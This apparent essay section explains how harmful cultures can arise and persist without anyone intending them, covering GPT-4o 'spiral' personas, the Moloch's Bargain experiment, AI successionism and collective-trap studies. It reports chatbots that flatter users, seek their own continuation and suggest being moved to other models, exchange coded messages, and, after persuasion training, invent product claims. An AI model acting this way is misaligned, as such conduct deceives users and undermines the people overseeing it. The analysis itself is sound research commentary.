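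The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going eight months later. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a 7 October proposal that OpenAI release the finished model for anyone to run, but not its training data or methods. OpenAI still offers versions of GPT-4o to developers, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end on 14 January 2027.

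The protests of August 2025 affected which model survived, since they kept GPT-4o in the app for another six months. If companies keep the models that people are most attached to, attachment helps a model survive in the same way that engagement helps a post spread. Lopez worries that future models will learn from this episode that such campaigns work, but they could equally learn that this one failed, since OpenAI withdrew the model anyway. The campaign is also poor evidence for a self-copying pattern of text, because people who miss a chatbot's humour or tone can ask for its return independently.

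### Douglas's predictions in late 2026

Douglas made four predictions. The most testable was that distinct strains would appear within about a year, some suited to long private relationships and others to fast public spread, and that they would appeal to different kinds of people. He said he would take it as evidence against strong selection if personas still had the same style and the same sort of user in late 2026. He would also count it against the parasite comparison if individual personas were still spreading by several routes at once.

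Little reported so far looks like separate strains. Lopez's March 2026 update describes the same spirals, the same talk of flames and awareness, and much the same projects as her September 2025 survey. Even weak inheritance should have had a visible effect by now. In the earlier example, with *h* at 0.1 and personas passing from user to user once a month, the average urge to be shared would have risen from 4 in April 2025 to 7.6 in October 2026 if the advantage stayed the same.

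That is some evidence against strong selection, but not much, because Lopez finds her cases by looking for spirals. Her sample would miss a strain that had swapped mysticism for business advice, and she would count an account that moved on to such a strain as having stopped. Her update also came months before the date Douglas set, gives no figures for the weeks after GPT-4o left the app, and relies heavily on examples from 2025. Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey since. Douglas allowed that strains might take longer to diverge if the number of cases stayed small, but added that parasitology would then be of little use for predicting what happens next, which seems to be roughly the current situation.

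His second prediction was that behaviour which helps personas spread, such as seeking continuity and forming dyads, would persist, while decorative features such as spirals and alchemical symbols would change. The behaviour has persisted, but the decoration was also still present in March 2026. This doesn't disprove the prediction, which is hard to test because Douglas had also foreseen that the decoration might persist. He reasoned that spirals might help a persona spread because people and models associate them with growth, and that religions keep some of their imagery for thousands of years.

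He also expected that if companies suppressed these personas, harder-to-spot versions would appear within months, and he suggested checking whether the changes looked like the result of reasoning or of blind selection. One case fits neither description well, because the idea of getting around the safeguards came from a human. The person in Moore and colleagues' study who kept pasting in the personality text had asked the chatbot for it to keep the persona despite new restrictions.

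Lastly, Douglas expected many mild cases of harm, some very severe ones, and few in between, though he was least sure of this. The existing samples could show this split even if it isn't real. People with mild cases have little reason to report them, and researchers and journalists look for the dramatic ones, so we would learn little about the middle from either of the studies described here.

He lists several reasons why the predictions could fail even if the comparison with parasites is basically sound. People and models can mix pieces of text freely, so strains may never become separate lineages. Developers replace models every few months, which could end a lineage before it adapts. They also control the training process, whereas no one redesigns the human body to resist parasites.

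### Explanations that need less selection

Training on human ratings rewards chatbots for winning approval, and that could explain much of what happened without any competition between seeds. A user who hopes a chatbot is conscious may therefore be told that it is. Moore and colleagues found signs of flattery or excessive agreement in more than 80% of chatbot messages, though they had no ordinary conversations for comparison. Lopez also found personas that rejected the spiral ideas, apparently mirroring users who did the same. In a case from her update, someone who had believed in a persona for six months confronted it, and ChatGPT answered that it had been trying to please, though Lopez points out that this answer may also have been an attempt to please.

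Approval does not explain why so many users got spirals in particular. A reader's comment on *Persona Parasitology* offers a partial answer. Vague spiritual prose is common in training text and holds some people's attention extremely well, so a model that developers reward for engagement could easily learn to produce it when a conversation turns toward spiritual topics. Learning to change a user's personality over months would be far harder, because training would have to connect a reward with things the model wrote long before. This argument and the drift that Anthropic saw in Claude make a shared tendency of models the most plausible source of the imagery.

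Users' own beliefs explain why they posted these texts. The commenter nostalgebraist objected that Lopez had described the texts closely but hardly described the people. He compared this to describing Christianity as a strange kind of text that makes people copy it, without mentioning that Christians believe it is true. Someone who thinks a conscious being is in trouble and wants its message shared will naturally share it. Lopez replied that altruism was only part of the reason, since the chatbots also inflated people's sense of their own importance. Another commenter suspected that many of them already felt that important before they spoke to a chatbot.

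This objection damages the picture of a helpless host, but it is compatible with selection. People's reasons for copying a variant determine its *w* in the selection rule. One commenter defended the evolutionary account by arguing that personas that claim to be conscious will spread better whether or not the claim is true. As nostalgebraist answered, that argument already depends on a theory of what motivates people to act, and without one nobody can predict which persona will spread.

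The remaining possibility is that the models were pursuing a plan. Lopez takes it seriously because people with very different interests ended up posting about the same few subjects, and because chatbots often suggested moving the persona to another company's model. Many manifestos were openly meant to influence the training of future models. She still thinks the harmful behaviour most likely arose without malice or much planning. Some of the chatbots exchanged messages in a code that their users probably did not read, but commenters noted that anyone could decode it in seconds, which made it a poor way to hide a plan. GPT-4o could also carry a plan between chats only through text that the user or ChatGPT's memory feature brought along. An agent that keeps its own notes and can post without help has fewer such limits, so the argument against a plan is weaker for the systems of late 2026 than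 for those of 2025.

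## How can a harmful culture arise when no one intends it?

Most of the evidence on the spiral personas pointed to something less deliberate than the hidden plan some observers saw in them. An *invisible-hand explanation* shows how people pursuing their own aims together produce a pattern that looks planned, without meaning to. The name comes from Adam Smith, who used the phrase for merchants who benefit the public while seeking their own profit, but the same kind of process can also do harm.

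### Patterns that look planned

In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling modelled segregated neighbourhoods with two kinds of coin on a chessboard. A coin stayed where it was if more than a third of its neighbours were its own kind, and otherwise moved to a free square where that was true. Suppose the two kinds alternate like the colours of the board, with the corners empty. A coin in the middle then has four neighbours of its own kind out of eight, and every coin on the board stays where it is.

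If we now remove some coins at random, a coin that loses two neighbours of its own kind has two left among six, exactly a third, so it moves. Its departure may push a similar neighbour below the limit, and its arrival elsewhere may do the same to a coin of the other kind. The moves usually end with large blocks of a single kind. In a widely used computer version, residents who want only 30% of their neighbours to be like them end up with about 70%. Someone who saw only the final board would probably guess that the residents had wanted to live apart. The same could happen in online groups if people don't mind being in a minority but leave when they feel alone.

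In *Invisible-Hand Explanations* (1978), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit set out what an explanation of an unintended pattern must show. The pattern has to look like something a person might have designed. The explanation must show how it resulted from the separate acts of people who did not have it in mind. It must spell out each step, and each should be something people in that position would ordinarily do. "The market did it" fails because it leaves out the steps. Ullmann-Margalit also distinguished how a pattern arose from why it lasts.

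Even a good account of this kind shows only how a pattern could have arisen. In American cities, people also deliberately used laws, lending and property contracts to keep Black families out of white districts, and Schelling acknowledged organised discrimination as a separate cause. Anyone who claims that nobody intended a harmful culture has to look for evidence that someone did, even if a model shows that the culture could have arisen without intent.

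### Competition that its participants dislike

The residents in Schelling's model end up with neighbours they can accept. *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, describes cases in which everyone dislikes the result. Its implicit question, which Andrew Critch quotes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), is who perpetuates the current system if everyone hates it. Alexander's answer is "Moloch", his name for competition that rewards people for giving up something they value. He took the name, which belongs to a god associated with child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg.

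Alexander gives the example of a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. The waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter that removes it costs $300 a month. If all the farms use filters, each earns $700. A farmer who switches the filter off earns $999 and leaves the others with $699. Every farmer has the same reason to do this, and if they all do, they earn nothing. News sites that compete for readers with alarming headlines may be in a similar position, even if their editors and most of their readers would prefer calmer ones.

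Critch adds that it often doesn't matter who takes each step. He calls this kind of process a *robust agent-agnostic process* and gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times and the group still arrives. Critch notes that it may even be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one member out of it.

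Critch's main example for AI is a story in which companies automate their management to keep up with competitors, and trade more and more with one another, until people no longer control the companies. He retells it with engineering automated first, and again with banks that automate to keep up with the companies' transactions. Each version ends the same way, because companies that hold back fall behind. Critch compares this pressure to a control loop, which corrects departures from a course. He advises against treating such processes as agents, and he doesn't think all of them are bad.

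A reader of the post objected that the stories assume companies nearly always make the most efficient change, even though large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers can push back. The account must also explain why companies that dislike where they are heading don't agree to stop. Mistrust, competition law and the number of parties can all prevent an agreement, but their effect varies by industry.

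The natural way to test whether a culture depends on one participant is to see what happens when that participant acts differently. If a newspaper gives up alarming headlines and its readers move to a rival that uses them, the spread of such headlines doesn't depend on that newspaper. But a single company's decision matters a great deal if the tone of public debate changes when one platform changes its ranking.

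### Selection without understanding

Douglas's *Optimisation* (2026) describes two ways behaviour can become very good at achieving something. In *predictive optimisation*, someone forecasts which action will work and chooses it, as a hacker does when looking for a way into a secure system. In *selective optimisation*, many variations occur and the ones that happen to work persist, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. Similarly, an editor can keep using a kind of headline without knowing why it works. Many cases, such as dog breeding, combine both kinds of optimisation.

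Cultures have acquired many useful practices through selection. Douglas has remarked that people did not know why their food preparation methods and social norms worked. For example, people in Mexico and Central America have cooked maize with lime or ash for thousands of years. This makes the vitamin niacin available and so prevents pellagra, a disease that can kill, but nobody knew about vitamins until the twentieth century.

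Harmful practices can develop in the same way. Suppose a website tries ten small random changes to its headlines each week and keeps the one that draws the most clicks. If the effects of the changes follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2%, the best of ten raises clicks by about 3.1% on average. After 30 weeks, clicks are about two and a half times their original level. If misleading headlines tend to draw clicks, many of the changes the website kept will have made its headlines more misleading, even if nobody on the staff knows what those changes had in common.

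Douglas thinks that people who mistake selection for planning assume someone intended the result and underestimate how much search produced it. They also expect the behaviour to adapt sensibly to new situations, which selected behaviour often fails to do. For example, some people say that "the system" is designed to stop them from ever owning a house. Douglas thinks they have often noticed something real but overestimate the design and malice behind it.

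Readers disagreed about which processes count as selection. One objected that gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, has no pool of candidates to choose from. Another answered that it resembles natural selection because both proceed by small local steps with little or no foresight. A third pointed out that planners can set up a selective process on purpose. The organiser of an art contest decides how the contest works without knowing what the winning picture will look like, and a company that tests headlines for clicks is in much the same position.

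### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran a contest of this kind with language models. They used small versions of two open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to be persuasive but to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience chose. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments on both versions.

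Nobody directly rewarded deception. After training, El and Zou had the models write about 1,024 new items in each category and used GPT-4o to check the texts for problems. The table gives results for the second method, which had a slightly higher average win rate. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's text to the untrained model's, so 50% would mean no improvement.

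| Problem | Qwen's win rate | Qwen's texts with the problem | Llama's win rate | Llama's texts with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Invented figures in campaign statements | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
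| Invented figures in social media posts | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten problems became more common, but most of the increases were small. The paper's abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is about three more posts in every hundred. That result is only for Qwen, and Llama's posts contained fewer invented figures after training. For sales and elections, the abstract pairs a gain from one model or training method with a harm from another, so neither pair shows a trade-off within a single trained model.

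In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention what the case was made of. After training, the pitch described the case as soft and flexible silicone, which was not in the product description. El and Zou checked for disinformation only by looking for figures that were missing from the source. This would catch a post about a bombing that raised the death toll from 78 to 80, but not a lie without numbers.

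The simulated audience is the weakest part of the experiment. Its personas were short sketches of film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced them with demographic profiles, the trained models still won, but the harms were less consistent. On average across models and methods, populist language rose by 19% and misrepresentation by 18%. Invented figures in campaign statements did not increase, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 6%.

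El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on real people. In 925 choices, 38 participants picked the trained Llama's pitch over the untrained one's 56.2% of the time, close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that the training made pitches more persuasive, but not that people preferred the misleading ones. Participants also never received a product, whereas a real customer whose "silicone" case turned out to be hard plastic might return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims, which might reduce the harm.

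The result with real people suggests why sellers would adopt such training. Suppose two sellers of identical products share 1,000 customers equally. If one trains its model, it gets 562 customers and its rival gets 438. If the rival does the same, each has 500 again. Both have now paid for training, and at the rates in the table, misleading pitches have risen from about 23 in every 1,000 to 26, even if neither seller wanted any of them.

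El and Zou trained each model only once. Training Llama multiplied the ratio of misleading to other pitches by about 1.14. If every further round had the same effect, misleading pitches would become the majority in round 28. But the experiment doesn't show that the effect would continue, and customers would have time to become suspicious.

### The spread of AI successionism

Selection can also act on people's beliefs about AI. *Successionism* is the view that AI should replace humanity. By May 2026 it was familiar enough for the general press to cover, as in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*. Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* examines why the view might spread, not whether it is true, though he considers it false and dangerous.

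Kulveit argues that it relieves *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to see themselves as good. He describes four other sources of tension, which affect other people too. People feel sad that machines may make them obsolete, and they dread extinction. They also want to be on the winning side of history, and they find it hard to reconcile the warnings with centuries in which technology mostly made life better.

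Believing that the feared outcome is good removes much of this discomfort, because builders can then see themselves as heroes and the loss as progress. Kulveit thinks no one has to design such a belief, because people keep recombining existing ideas until some combination catches on. He lists several of these ideas, including disgust at human cruelty, the moral case against favouring one's own species, and the roboticist Hans Moravec's description of future machines as our "mind children". Chatbot personas may contribute more, since those that claim to be conscious do better when they convince people that AIs deserve moral consideration.

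These steps are ordinary enough to meet Ullmann-Margalit's standard, but Kulveit supports them with quotations rather than measurements. Successionism is also only one way to relieve the discomfort, and he says it is less common than other justifications, such as that the risk is low or that it is better if "the good guys" build AI first. His theory therefore explains why builders would want some comforting belief better than it explains why any of them would choose successionism.

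A commenter doubted that successionists feel the discomfort, and suggested that most never seriously consider the dangers because they assume progress is good. A survey could help decide between the two accounts. If Kulveit is right, developers who once took the risks seriously should be more likely to become successionists than those who never did.

None of this shows that successionism is false. If a belief would spread equally well whether or not it was true, its popularity is no evidence either way, and people still have to judge the arguments for it. *Alignment and Succession*, for example, argues that letting every being pursue its own desires leads to succession anyway, because researchers will achieve their goal of building powerful AI and the AI will then achieve its goal of taking over. An opponent could answer this by rejecting the principle or denying that such an AI would want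 to take over, but not by explaining why somebody finds the conclusion comforting.

Kulveit's method can also be applied to his own side. The AI researcher Richard Ngo commented that one could write a very similar essay about AI safety. Another commenter mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people who fear AI enjoy feeling that they know a very important secret. A third wondered whether near-certainty of disaster is a comfortable belief, since further bad news hurts less and failure no longer seems like one's own fault. In what appears to be Kulveit's reply to Ngo, he says he has overlapping concerns about beliefs in AI doom and has notes for an essay about them.

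He defends his suspicion of successionism by arguing that ethics and long-range forecasting are so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position. He expects people without some training in philosophy to adopt whichever position fits what they already believe. This is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it applies equally to confident opponents of successionism.

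### Who is responsible when nobody wanted the outcome?

Someone is often responsible for a harm that no one wanted. A driver who texts at the wheel doesn't want to hit anyone, but is still responsible if they do.

Part of the difference is in what people chose. Selection favours whatever meets some criterion, and where companies are involved, somebody usually picked the criterion. El and Zou chose to train on the audience's reactions, with no penalty for false claims. They suggest that developers could also check for deception during training, although no set of checks would catch everything. Twitter's engineers decided how much a predicted reply should count in the ranking, and they could have changed the weights, even though they did not pick the angry posts that rose to the top.

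What people could foresee also matters. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on campaign statements through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the job as unsafe, but it accepted the same kind of training for sales pitches and social media posts. OpenAI had evidently foreseen trouble in politics, so a company would struggle to argue that no one could have imagined similar trouble in advertising. People can also foresee more with experience. OpenAI may have had no way to predict the spiral personas of early 2025, but a company that trains a chatbot on users' approval today knows about them.

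The law does not always depend on intent either. The American consumer protection statute that El and Zou quote bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and its wording does not mention the seller's intent.

A seller that misleads its customers has still misled them if every competitor does it too. Companies often reply that a rival would have done the same thing if they had held back. This amounts to saying that the process is agent-agnostic, and it may be true, but the harm each company does is the same either way. On Alexander's lake, a farmer's waste does the same damage whether or not the others use filters. The first farmer to switch off his filter gains $299 a month and costs the other 999 farms $1 each, or $999 in all. Each neighbour may not notice the loss, but together they lose more than three times what he gains.

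Competition limits what anyone can reasonably ask of a single firm. If every other farm has stopped using filters, a farmer who keeps his filter running loses $299 a month and will eventually go out of business. It would be unfair to blame him for switching it off, but he could fairly be blamed for opposing a rule that made everyone use filters, since he would earn $700 a month under that rule instead of nothing.

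Critch treats agents and competitive pressure as compatible explanations, much as biology and chemistry both describe the human body. Together they suggest two remedies, giving each agent better aims and changing the terms on which agents compete. He considers both valuable and arguably necessary. A company can therefore be one of many causes of a harmful culture and still be responsible for its own part.

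How large that part is depends on facts that an invisible-hand model leaves out, such as what the company's own tests showed, what the alternatives would have cost, and what the company did once it knew of the harm. Users contribute too, because their clicks train the ranking, but each user sees only one feed, while the company has data on all of them. Most of the relevant evidence is in internal documents and experiments, so outsiders can often show that a harmful culture could have arisen by accident, but they can seldom find out whether it did.

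## How can a culture be stable when the people in it do not endorse it?

Why a harmful culture lasts is a separate question from how it arose. It can last without anyone's approval if it is an *equilibrium*, a state that persists because no one gains by departing from it alone, or because something corrects small departures. Alexander's polluted lake is an example because every fish farmer dislikes the pollution, but none can afford to clean it up alone.

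*Endorsement* can mean that people now approve of the state of their culture, or that they would approve of it after informed reflection. Surveys and experiments nearly always measure present approval.

An office where everyone answers work messages at night might keep the custom for one of three reasons. The staff may all want it to end, and know that their colleagues agree, but fear that anyone who stops alone will look lazy. They may each want it to end but wrongly believe that everybody else likes it. Or they may have worked this way for so long that they now approve of it. A private survey would reveal discontent in the first two cases but not in the third.

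### When nobody can leave alone

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for people who use a product but would be better off if it did not exist. In 2023 they asked American college students to put a price on deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students first priced deactivating only their own account, then priced doing so when the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at their university to deactivate theirs. Finally, they chose whether to have every participant's account deactivated, including their own, and said how much they would pay or need to be paid for this.

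The researchers designed the payments to encourage honest answers. A computer would draw an offer at random, and a selected student who had asked for less would be paid that offer to leave the platform. Students therefore risked missing a deal they wanted if they asked for too much, or leaving for less than the platform was worth to them if they asked for too little.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
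| Average payment users wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users wanted if the others had been asked too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for all participants to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Average amount non-users would pay for all participants to leave | $65 | $39 |
| Users who preferred that all participants leave, with no payment | 60% | 46% |

Compared with a campus without TikTok, the average user valued using TikTok alongside everyone else at −$24, and leaving while everyone else stayed at −$79, which is $55 worse. Non-users, who really were left out, valued their own position at −$65, reasonably close to the users' figure for leaving. People can therefore want a large payment for giving up a platform because its popularity makes life without it worse, not because they are glad it exists. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked why people kept using platforms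 they would rather be without, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

The TikTok result is stronger than the Instagram result, because fewer than half of Instagram users preferred that everyone leave and the sample included only 25 non-users of Instagram. Many users of both platforms were glad to have them. The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps, and people wanted a substantial payment for everyone to lose those, so the results don't just reflect a dislike of phones or technology companies.

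Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may value the platforms more. No mass deactivation took place, because it depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, which the researchers never managed. Students in the Instagram experiment had put the chance of reaching that target at 45% on average. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions came close to deception. The length of the break may also matter, since 60% of TikTok users chose a month without the app on campus, but only 33% said they would rather live in a world without it.

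The students' prices also suggest that an agreement to leave would be hard to keep. About 70% of users on each platform wanted to be paid to leave even if the other participants had been asked to leave too. They may have wanted to stay in touch with people elsewhere or, as Bursztyn and colleagues suggest, enjoyed being among the few on campus with access. Whatever the reason, someone who agreed to leave with everybody else would often be tempted to come back.

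Parents face a similar conflict over AI. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked 993 American parents what they would pay for a $60, three-month AI subscription for their teenager. Parents offered about $11 (over 60%) more if 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI than if 20% did. In follow-up experiments, high use by others did not raise parents' opinion of the technology, so they were probably responding to pressure rather than taking its popularity as evidence that it was good.

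The researchers told a random half of the parents about a field experiment in which students who had used AI for a semester scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning when tested without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking skills, but they offered about as much for the subscription as the other parents did. They were, however, more likely to prefer a world where no students were allowed to use AI (57%, compared with 44% of the other parents).

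Fear of falling behind is only part of the explanation. Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits* reports that 20% of the parents who supported a ban but still permitted AI mentioned that fear, while more than 70% of parents said AI would help their children in the short run. A child could get some of that help even if no classmates used AI. Reported discontent also depends on which alternative researchers offer. The Institute for Family Studies' *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools by 3 to 1* reports that 75% of parents supported a pause, which is a much smaller step than a world without AI in education.

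### How AI agents could remove the better outcome

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates how AI agents could make such a trap worse. Suppose that each office worker loses 1 unit of comfort by answering messages at night and 3*x* units by ignoring them, where *x* is the share of the others who answer. The loss from ignoring messages grows with *x* because a worker looks less reliable when more colleagues reply.

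If everyone answers, a worker who stops saves 1 but loses 3. If nobody answers, a worker who starts loses 1 and gains nothing. Both customs are therefore stable, although everyone is better off when nobody answers. The tipping point is where the two costs are equal:

3x = 1, so x = 1/3

When *x* is above one third, a worker does better by answering, so *x* rises until everyone answers; when it is below one third, a worker does better by stopping. Once everyone answers, more than two-thirds of the workers would have to stop together to end the custom.

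Now suppose the office adds AI agents that always answer, and managers compare workers with them as well as with one another. If agents are a share *a* of those who count, and a share *h* of the people answer, then

x = a + (1 − a)·h

| Agents among those who count | People who must stop together | Cost to each person if all people stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | more than 67% | 0 |
| 10% | more than 74% | 0.3 |
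| 20% | more than 83% | 0.6 |
| 30% | more than 95% | 0.9 |
| 40% | no number is enough | 1.2 |

At 40%, *x* can't fall below 0.4, so a worker always loses at least 1.2 by ignoring messages and 1 by answering them, and the better equilibrium no longer exists. An agreement among the people to stop answering would not help, because each would still lose 1.2 instead of 1. If surveyors asked the workers whether they all wanted to stop, they would say no. To learn that the workers disliked the situation, the surveyors would have to ask about an office without the agents, where the workers would lose nothing by stopping together.

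The game assumes that everyone has the same costs, sees the true value of *x* and responds only to these costs, that the penalty rises in proportion to *x*, and that the agents never change. The most doubtful assumption is that an agent's reply counts as much as a person's. If it counted half as much, the lowest possible *x* with 40% agents would be 0.25, and the good equilibrium would still be possible. The office could also program its agents to be silent at night. With these numbers, silent agents would have to make up more than two-thirds of those counted to rule out the bad equilibrium, while agents that always answer would need to make up just over one-third to rule out the good one. If the penalty were 2*x*, both thresholds would be one-half.

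Stopping is also easier in the game than in the social media experiment. The game's workers stop without payment once enough others have stopped, whereas most TikTok and Instagram users still wanted money to stop.

### When people misjudge one another

Psychologists call it *pluralistic ignorance* when most members of a group privately reject a norm but believe that most others accept it. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) gives several examples. Prentice and Miller found in 1993 that students were less comfortable with heavy drinking than they thought other students were. O'Gorman found that white Americans in the late 1960s greatly exaggerated other white people's support for segregation. In both cases, people could go along with a custom because they misjudged how many others wanted it.

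The economist Timur Kuran studied how such mistakes persist. He used the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* he applied it to the Soviet Union, where people hid their opposition from neighbours who were also hiding theirs. Each person's false show of support gave others evidence that the support was real.

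Such a state can end suddenly. Suppose ten colleagues privately dislike a custom, and each will say so once enough others have. One will speak without waiting for anyone, two will speak after two others have, and the remaining seven are waiting for 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 others respectively. The first person speaks and nobody follows. But if one of the two people waiting for two others needed to hear from only one, that person would speak, then the next, until all ten had spoken. The group has almost identical opinions in both cases and would look equally content the day before, so a sudden collapse can surprise even the people who take part in it.

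This explains why people would comply with a norm they dislike, but not why they would punish others for breaking it. Centola and colleagues suggest that people who comply only to fit in worry that others can tell. Criticising those who break the norm is an easy way to look sincere. For example, someone who pretends to understand a fashionable scholar can mock colleagues who fail to appreciate him, which gives those colleagues a reason to pretend too.

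They tested this idea in a computer model of 1,000 people on a grid, each with eight neighbours. Fewer than 1% believed in the norm, and their belief never weakened. The rest opposed it, with convictions spread evenly between 0 and 0.38. The pressure on a person was the share of neighbours who enforced the norm minus the share who enforced its opposite. An opponent complied when the pressure exceeded their conviction, and also enforced the norm when it did so by more than 0.125. This margin represented the burden of enforcing.

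If three of a person's eight neighbours enforce the norm and none opposes it, the pressure is 0.375. Nearly every opponent would comply, and the two-thirds with convictions below 0.25 would also enforce the norm. This adds to the pressure on their own neighbours, and the norm can spread until almost everyone enforces it, even though almost everyone dislikes it. By then the original believers no longer need to enforce it.

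Five believers scattered at random failed to spread the norm, while a cluster of the same size could spread it to nearly everyone. When everyone could see everyone else, a tiny minority never succeeded, although universal enforcement would have lasted if it had begun. Links to distant people also hindered the spread. When the researchers replaced more than 1% of local links with random ones, the norm spread less, and above 10% it did not spread at all. Centola and colleagues explain this as a sampling problem, in which people with only local links see an unrepresentative part of the population.

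The model shows that such enforcement is possible, but not that it is common. Centola and colleagues say they know of no empirical study that clearly favours their mechanism over others, and it is hard to prove that someone who enforces a norm secretly dislikes it. Real neighbours also talk to each other. In a study of vegetarian housing cooperatives, Kitts found that close local ties made people's view of a norm more accurate, because members admitted to friends that they broke the rules.

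### Why punishment can protect almost any norm

Even people who know one another's real opinions can keep following a norm they dislike if they expect to be punished for breaking it. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) showed mathematically that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, including behaviour that benefits nobody, if people also punish those who fail to punish.

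For example, suppose each member of a group of ten loses 1 point by following a custom. If someone breaks it, the other nine each fine them 0.5 points, so the violator saves 1 point but loses 4.5. Imposing a fine takes 0.2 points from the punisher, but a member who refuses to punish is also fined a total of 4.5. Each member therefore does better by following the custom and punishing violators, whether the custom is sharing food or wearing painful shoes. A member would gain by breaking the custom only if following it took more than 4.5 points.

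This result depends on punishing those who don't punish. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that people who punish benefit the whole group but lower their own payoff. Others can obey the rule and leave the punishing to them, so punishment may never become common. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) examined how punishment could persist in large groups. An important part of its answer is that punishers lose little when hardly anyone breaks the rule. In the group of ten, if each person breaks it by mistake 1% of the time, being ready to punish the other nine lowers a person's payoff by an average of only 0.018 per round.

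Boyd and Richerson's result explains why an unpopular norm can last once enough people enforce it, but a group needs some other process to reach that point, so some possible norms may never appear. In a group of ten where nobody follows the custom, the first person to punish would pay 1.8 to fine the other nine. Each of them would lose only 0.5, while following the custom costs 1, so they would still be better off ignoring it.

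### How AI could strengthen or weaken unpopular norms

Punishment would be easier to sustain if enforcement took less effort. An AI system could read every message in an office and report every violation with almost no effort from the people there. If it acted without human help, nobody would have to punish colleagues for failing to report one another. This kind of enforcement is practical, since software already removes prohibited posts from social media on a large scale. But to show that it sustains an unpopular norm, researchers would have to compare what people do with what they say in private, before and after enforcement becomes easier.

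The Emperor's Dilemma model suggests that making enforcement easier could have a large effect. If enforcing a norm took no effort, the share of its opponents who would enforce it under pressure from three of their eight neighbours would rise from two-thirds to 99%. But opponents who still break the norm can pressure others to break it too, and in the model they do so more readily when enforcement is easier. Easier enforcement is therefore most dangerous when only one side has it, as when an employer can monitor staff but they cannot monitor the employer.

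AI could also create false signs of consensus. In the same model, three fake accounts among the eight that each person sees would be enough to make most people enforce a norm they dislike. Solomon Asch found a similar effect in an experiment reported in 1951, in which participants often agreed with an obviously wrong answer after the rest of the group, who were actors, had given it. The actors sat in the same room, though, and people may give much less weight to strangers online. But if people expect many accounts to be fake, they may also dismiss a genuine majority, which would make it harder to discover that a norm is unpopular.

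Companies can also strengthen a trap by making things worse for people who don't use the product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the green bubbles that iPhones show around messages from Android phones, which can make non-users stand out. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators should pay particular attention to such features because they can raise demand without improving the product. An AI assistant that marked letters as "written without AI" could have the same effect if readers began to treat the label as a sign of carelessness.

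Private polling could counter this. Centola and colleagues report that the false agreement among Asch's participants disappeared when they could answer anonymously. An AI system could question a whole company at little cost and publish the totals, and the office workers might learn that nearly everyone wants quiet evenings. But people must trust that their answers will stay private, and they may not if their employer runs the system. The results also have to reach everyone, since people who learn the truth separately may not know that the others know it too.

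A poll is less useful when the office workers all know already that their colleagues want to stop, because it doesn't change the penalty for stopping first. They need a way to stop together. An AI assistant could collect promises of the form "I will stop if 70% of my colleagues do" and announce the result only when enough people had signed. In the game without agents, that would be enough, because nobody would gain by starting again.

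The evidence on coordinated exit comes mainly from social media users. A majority of TikTok users chose to switch off every participant's account when they had the option, which suggests demand for coordinated exit. The researchers did not manage to recruit two-thirds of students at any university, which shows how hard it can be to reach everyone, though they were recruiting for a paid study and not organising an exit. Many users wanted payment to leave even when the others had been asked too, so a promise without a penalty might not last. A rule from the school or employer would avoid that problem, but it would also bind the people who liked things as they were.

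### When people approve of what shaped them

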